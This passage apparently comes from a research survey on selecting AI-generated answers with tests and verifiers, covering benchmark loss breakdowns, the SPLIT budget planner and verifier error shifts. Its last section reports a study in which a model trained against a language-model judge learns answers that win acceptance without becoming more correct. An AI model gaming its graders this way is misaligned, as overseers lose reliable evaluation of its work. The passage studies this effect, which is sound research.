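For example, suppose three of ten programs are correct. The tests give the same pattern for those three and one wrong program, and a different pattern for the other six. The ideal selector picks from the group of four and is right 75% of the time, so the tests account for a loss of 25 percentage points. If the real selector picks one of the other six, it accounts for the remaining 75 points.

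In the main analysis, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 500 programs for each task, as well as the tests. The selector was CodeT, which looks for groups of programs that agree with one another and with the tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks in each category for four sets of programming problems.

| Result | MBPP+ | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program selected | 77.5 | 84.1 | 26.3 | 54.7 |
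| Lost by the selector | 6.7 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Lost by the tests | 6.5 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 18.6 |
| No correct program | 9.3 | 6.1 | 57.1 | 19.7 |

On LiveCodeBench, most failures could only be fixed by a better generator. On BigCodeBench, the tests accounted for more than twice as much loss as the selector. By the data-processing inequality, no new rule for using the same test results can recover the loss from the tests.

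Tests can miss a mistake. In an example from Stroebl and colleagues, a program that should have returned the positive numbers in a list also removed their decimal parts. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

The selector's share of the loss is an upper limit on what a better selector could recover, because the ideal selector uses the answer key to decide which pattern of test results is best. Suppose the correct programs for a task pass test A and fail test B, while an equal number of wrong programs do the reverse. The results separate the two groups perfectly, but without further evidence a real selector could only guess which test is faulty. The calculation still attributes the resulting loss to the selector.

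Using a bigger model to write the tests had little effect. When Galanti and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one and kept the same programs, CodeT's accuracy changed by 0.5 percentage points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. Human-written tests did much better than generated ones on BigCodeBench. With 50 programs per task from a compressed version of the smaller model, selection was right 68% of the time with some of the benchmark's own tests and 54% with generated ones.

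### Planning a budget from a pilot

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide which generators to use, how many candidates to draw and how much checking to do. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses a pilot to estimate the terms of the success formula, predicts the accuracy of every option that fits the budget, and chooses the one with the highest prediction. Iyengar tested SPLIT on public data covering mathematics, science questions, programming and software agents, using half of the tasks to calibrate the predictions and the other half to measure the results.

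The version of SPLIT best suited to each setting came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best option in hindsight. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The table gives the largest average loss for five of these rules. The verifier for MATH was simulated, with known error rates.

| Fixed rule | Largest loss (points) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost | 20.7 | MATH |
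| Divide the budget equally among all models | 16.7 | MATH |
| Use the strongest model | 12.7 | MATH |
| Submit a random patch without using the verifier | 3.6 | SWE-Bench Verified |
| Always accept patches that score 0.5 or higher | 2.6 | SWE-Bench Verified |

When the budget was too small for even one answer from the strongest model, SPLIT drew three answers from a smaller model and was right 36% of the time. On SWE-Bench Verified, the best threshold depended on the number of patches. SPLIT did not use the verifier when it had one patch, used a lenient threshold with two, and used a stricter one with four or more.

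SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. Let e be the forecast accuracy of an option minus its true accuracy. The chosen option has the highest forecast, so its forecast is at least as high as that of the truly best option. Rearranging this gives

loss ≤ e(chosen option) − e(best option)

An error that affects two options equally cancels out when they are compared. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the largest forecast error among 13 options averaged 6.0 points, but the average loss from choosing the wrong option was 0.6 points. Most of the forecast error arose because one half of the tasks was harder than the other, which affected every option.

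These results depend on a suitable model of the verifier. On SWE-Bench Verified, the version of SPLIT that used the same error rates for every bug lost 2.4 points, almost as much as always using a threshold of 0.5, while the version that let the rates vary between bugs lost 0.3. Simple rules also did well in some settings. With real tests on CodeContests, SPLIT's advantage over using the strongest model was too small to distinguish from chance.

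### When the candidates change

A new generator changes how much information a verifier provides by changing the base rate of correct answers. It can also change the verifier's error rates, because its mistakes may be easier or harder to detect.

The choice of wrong candidates in a pilot can therefore decide which verifier looks best. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and prompting method on statements about 400 videos. Some wrong statements denied an event in the video, while others closely matched the content of the correct statements. The combination that best rejected denials was 8.9 percentage points less accurate on the matched statements than the best combination for those, though the 95% interval was wide, from 2.5 to 15.3 points. The combination that best rejected denials also kept most of its accuracy on them without the video, so the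 wording must have helped it.

A stronger generator's mistakes are often harder to catch. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models on HumanEval, more accurate models generally had higher false positive rates, with a rank correlation of 0.97. If a set of tests is measured with a weak generator, the measured false positive rate will probably be too low for a strong one.

For verifiers that give numerical scores, a fixed threshold may be why they accept a larger model's wrong answers more often. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers on MATH-500 from two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still favored the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would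 produce.

This happens if the stronger generator's answers all score higher, whether correct or wrong. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves 2.56 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them gives a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. If every score rises by half a standard deviation, the rates at the old threshold become 0.96 and 0.22, and the likelihood ratio of an acceptance falls from 9 to 4.4. Raising the threshold by the same amount restores the original rates, because the scores still separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as before. If every candidate comes from the same generator, the shift doesn't change which one scores highest. Unit tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust.

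Coverage estimates from old pilot data can also be wrong. Iyengar treated 175 software agents as repeated attempts at the same bugs and used the 16 oldest to predict how many bugs the rest would fix. The forecasts were far too low because the later agents were much stronger.

### Training against the verifier

A language-model judge's errors have patterns that a model can learn to exploit, unlike the random flips of Hou's noisy grader. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models to satisfy such a judge and measured how the judge's error rates changed.

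In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The same model, which never saw the answer key, then judged the answers. Training made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and Zhou repeated the process once with the updated model. Zhou measured true accuracy on 1,319 test problems by exact comparison with the answer key.

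The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. To test whether the training method was responsible, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key instead. With that reward, the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed.

The table compares two ways of judging answers from before and after training. The false positive rates come from Zhou, and the information is calculated from the reported rates.

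| Judging method | False positive rate, before | After | Information before (bits) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer shown | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| Solve the problem without seeing the answer, then compare | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Training removed more than nine tenths of the information in the ordinary judge's verdicts. At the new error rates, selection accuracy with this judge can be at most 0.21, barely above the base rate. Error rates measured in a pilot before the training would have given a limit of 0.28.

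Asking the judge to be more careful did not solve the problem. When Zhou told it to work out the answer independently and reject the candidate if unsure, its false positive rate on the trained model's answers was still 0.719 on a subset of 128 test problems, compared with 0.89 for the ordinary judge. The rate fell to 0.012 when the judge had to write down its own answer before using the candidate, even though it could still see the candidate.

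Zhou uses an information bound to show that the candidate answer influenced the judge's supposedly independent calculation. The judge could solve 93% of these problems without help. If its own answer did not depend on the candidate, it would accept a wrong candidate only when it made the same mistake, which could happen at most 7% of the time. The actual rate exceeded this limit by Δ = 0.65. By Pinsker's inequality, the judge's answer and the candidate must then share at least 2Δ² nats of information, or 1.2 bits. This bound assumes that the judge followed its instructions to solve the problem and then compare the answers.

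Judges that had not taken part in the training also became more likely to accept the trained model's mistakes. The false positive rate rose from 0.48 to 0.57 for a Llama judge and from 0.76 to 0.92 for a Gemma judge. After training, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted 255 wrong answers that they had not all accepted before. For 117 of these, all three had rejected the model's earlier answer to the same problem. Even when the training reward was unanimous acceptance by the three judges, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

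Selection without training has a different effect. Zhou drew 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and selected one that the judge accepted. With one candidate, 27% of selected programs passed hidden tests, and with 16 candidates, 29% did. Over the same range, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and this pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The judge's error rates for individual programs did not change. The gap grew because the judge was more likely to accept at least one program from a larger pool.

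The damage from training depends on how often the generator is wrong, because the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. In the main experiment, Zhou kept accuracy near 20% by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was 9 percentage points. The effect also varied between runs. With a Gemma model as both generator and judge, the acceptance rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly the same in the other two.

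Making the judge solve the problem first helps only if the judge can solve it. On the programming problems, this instruction reduced the gap with 16 candidates from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.
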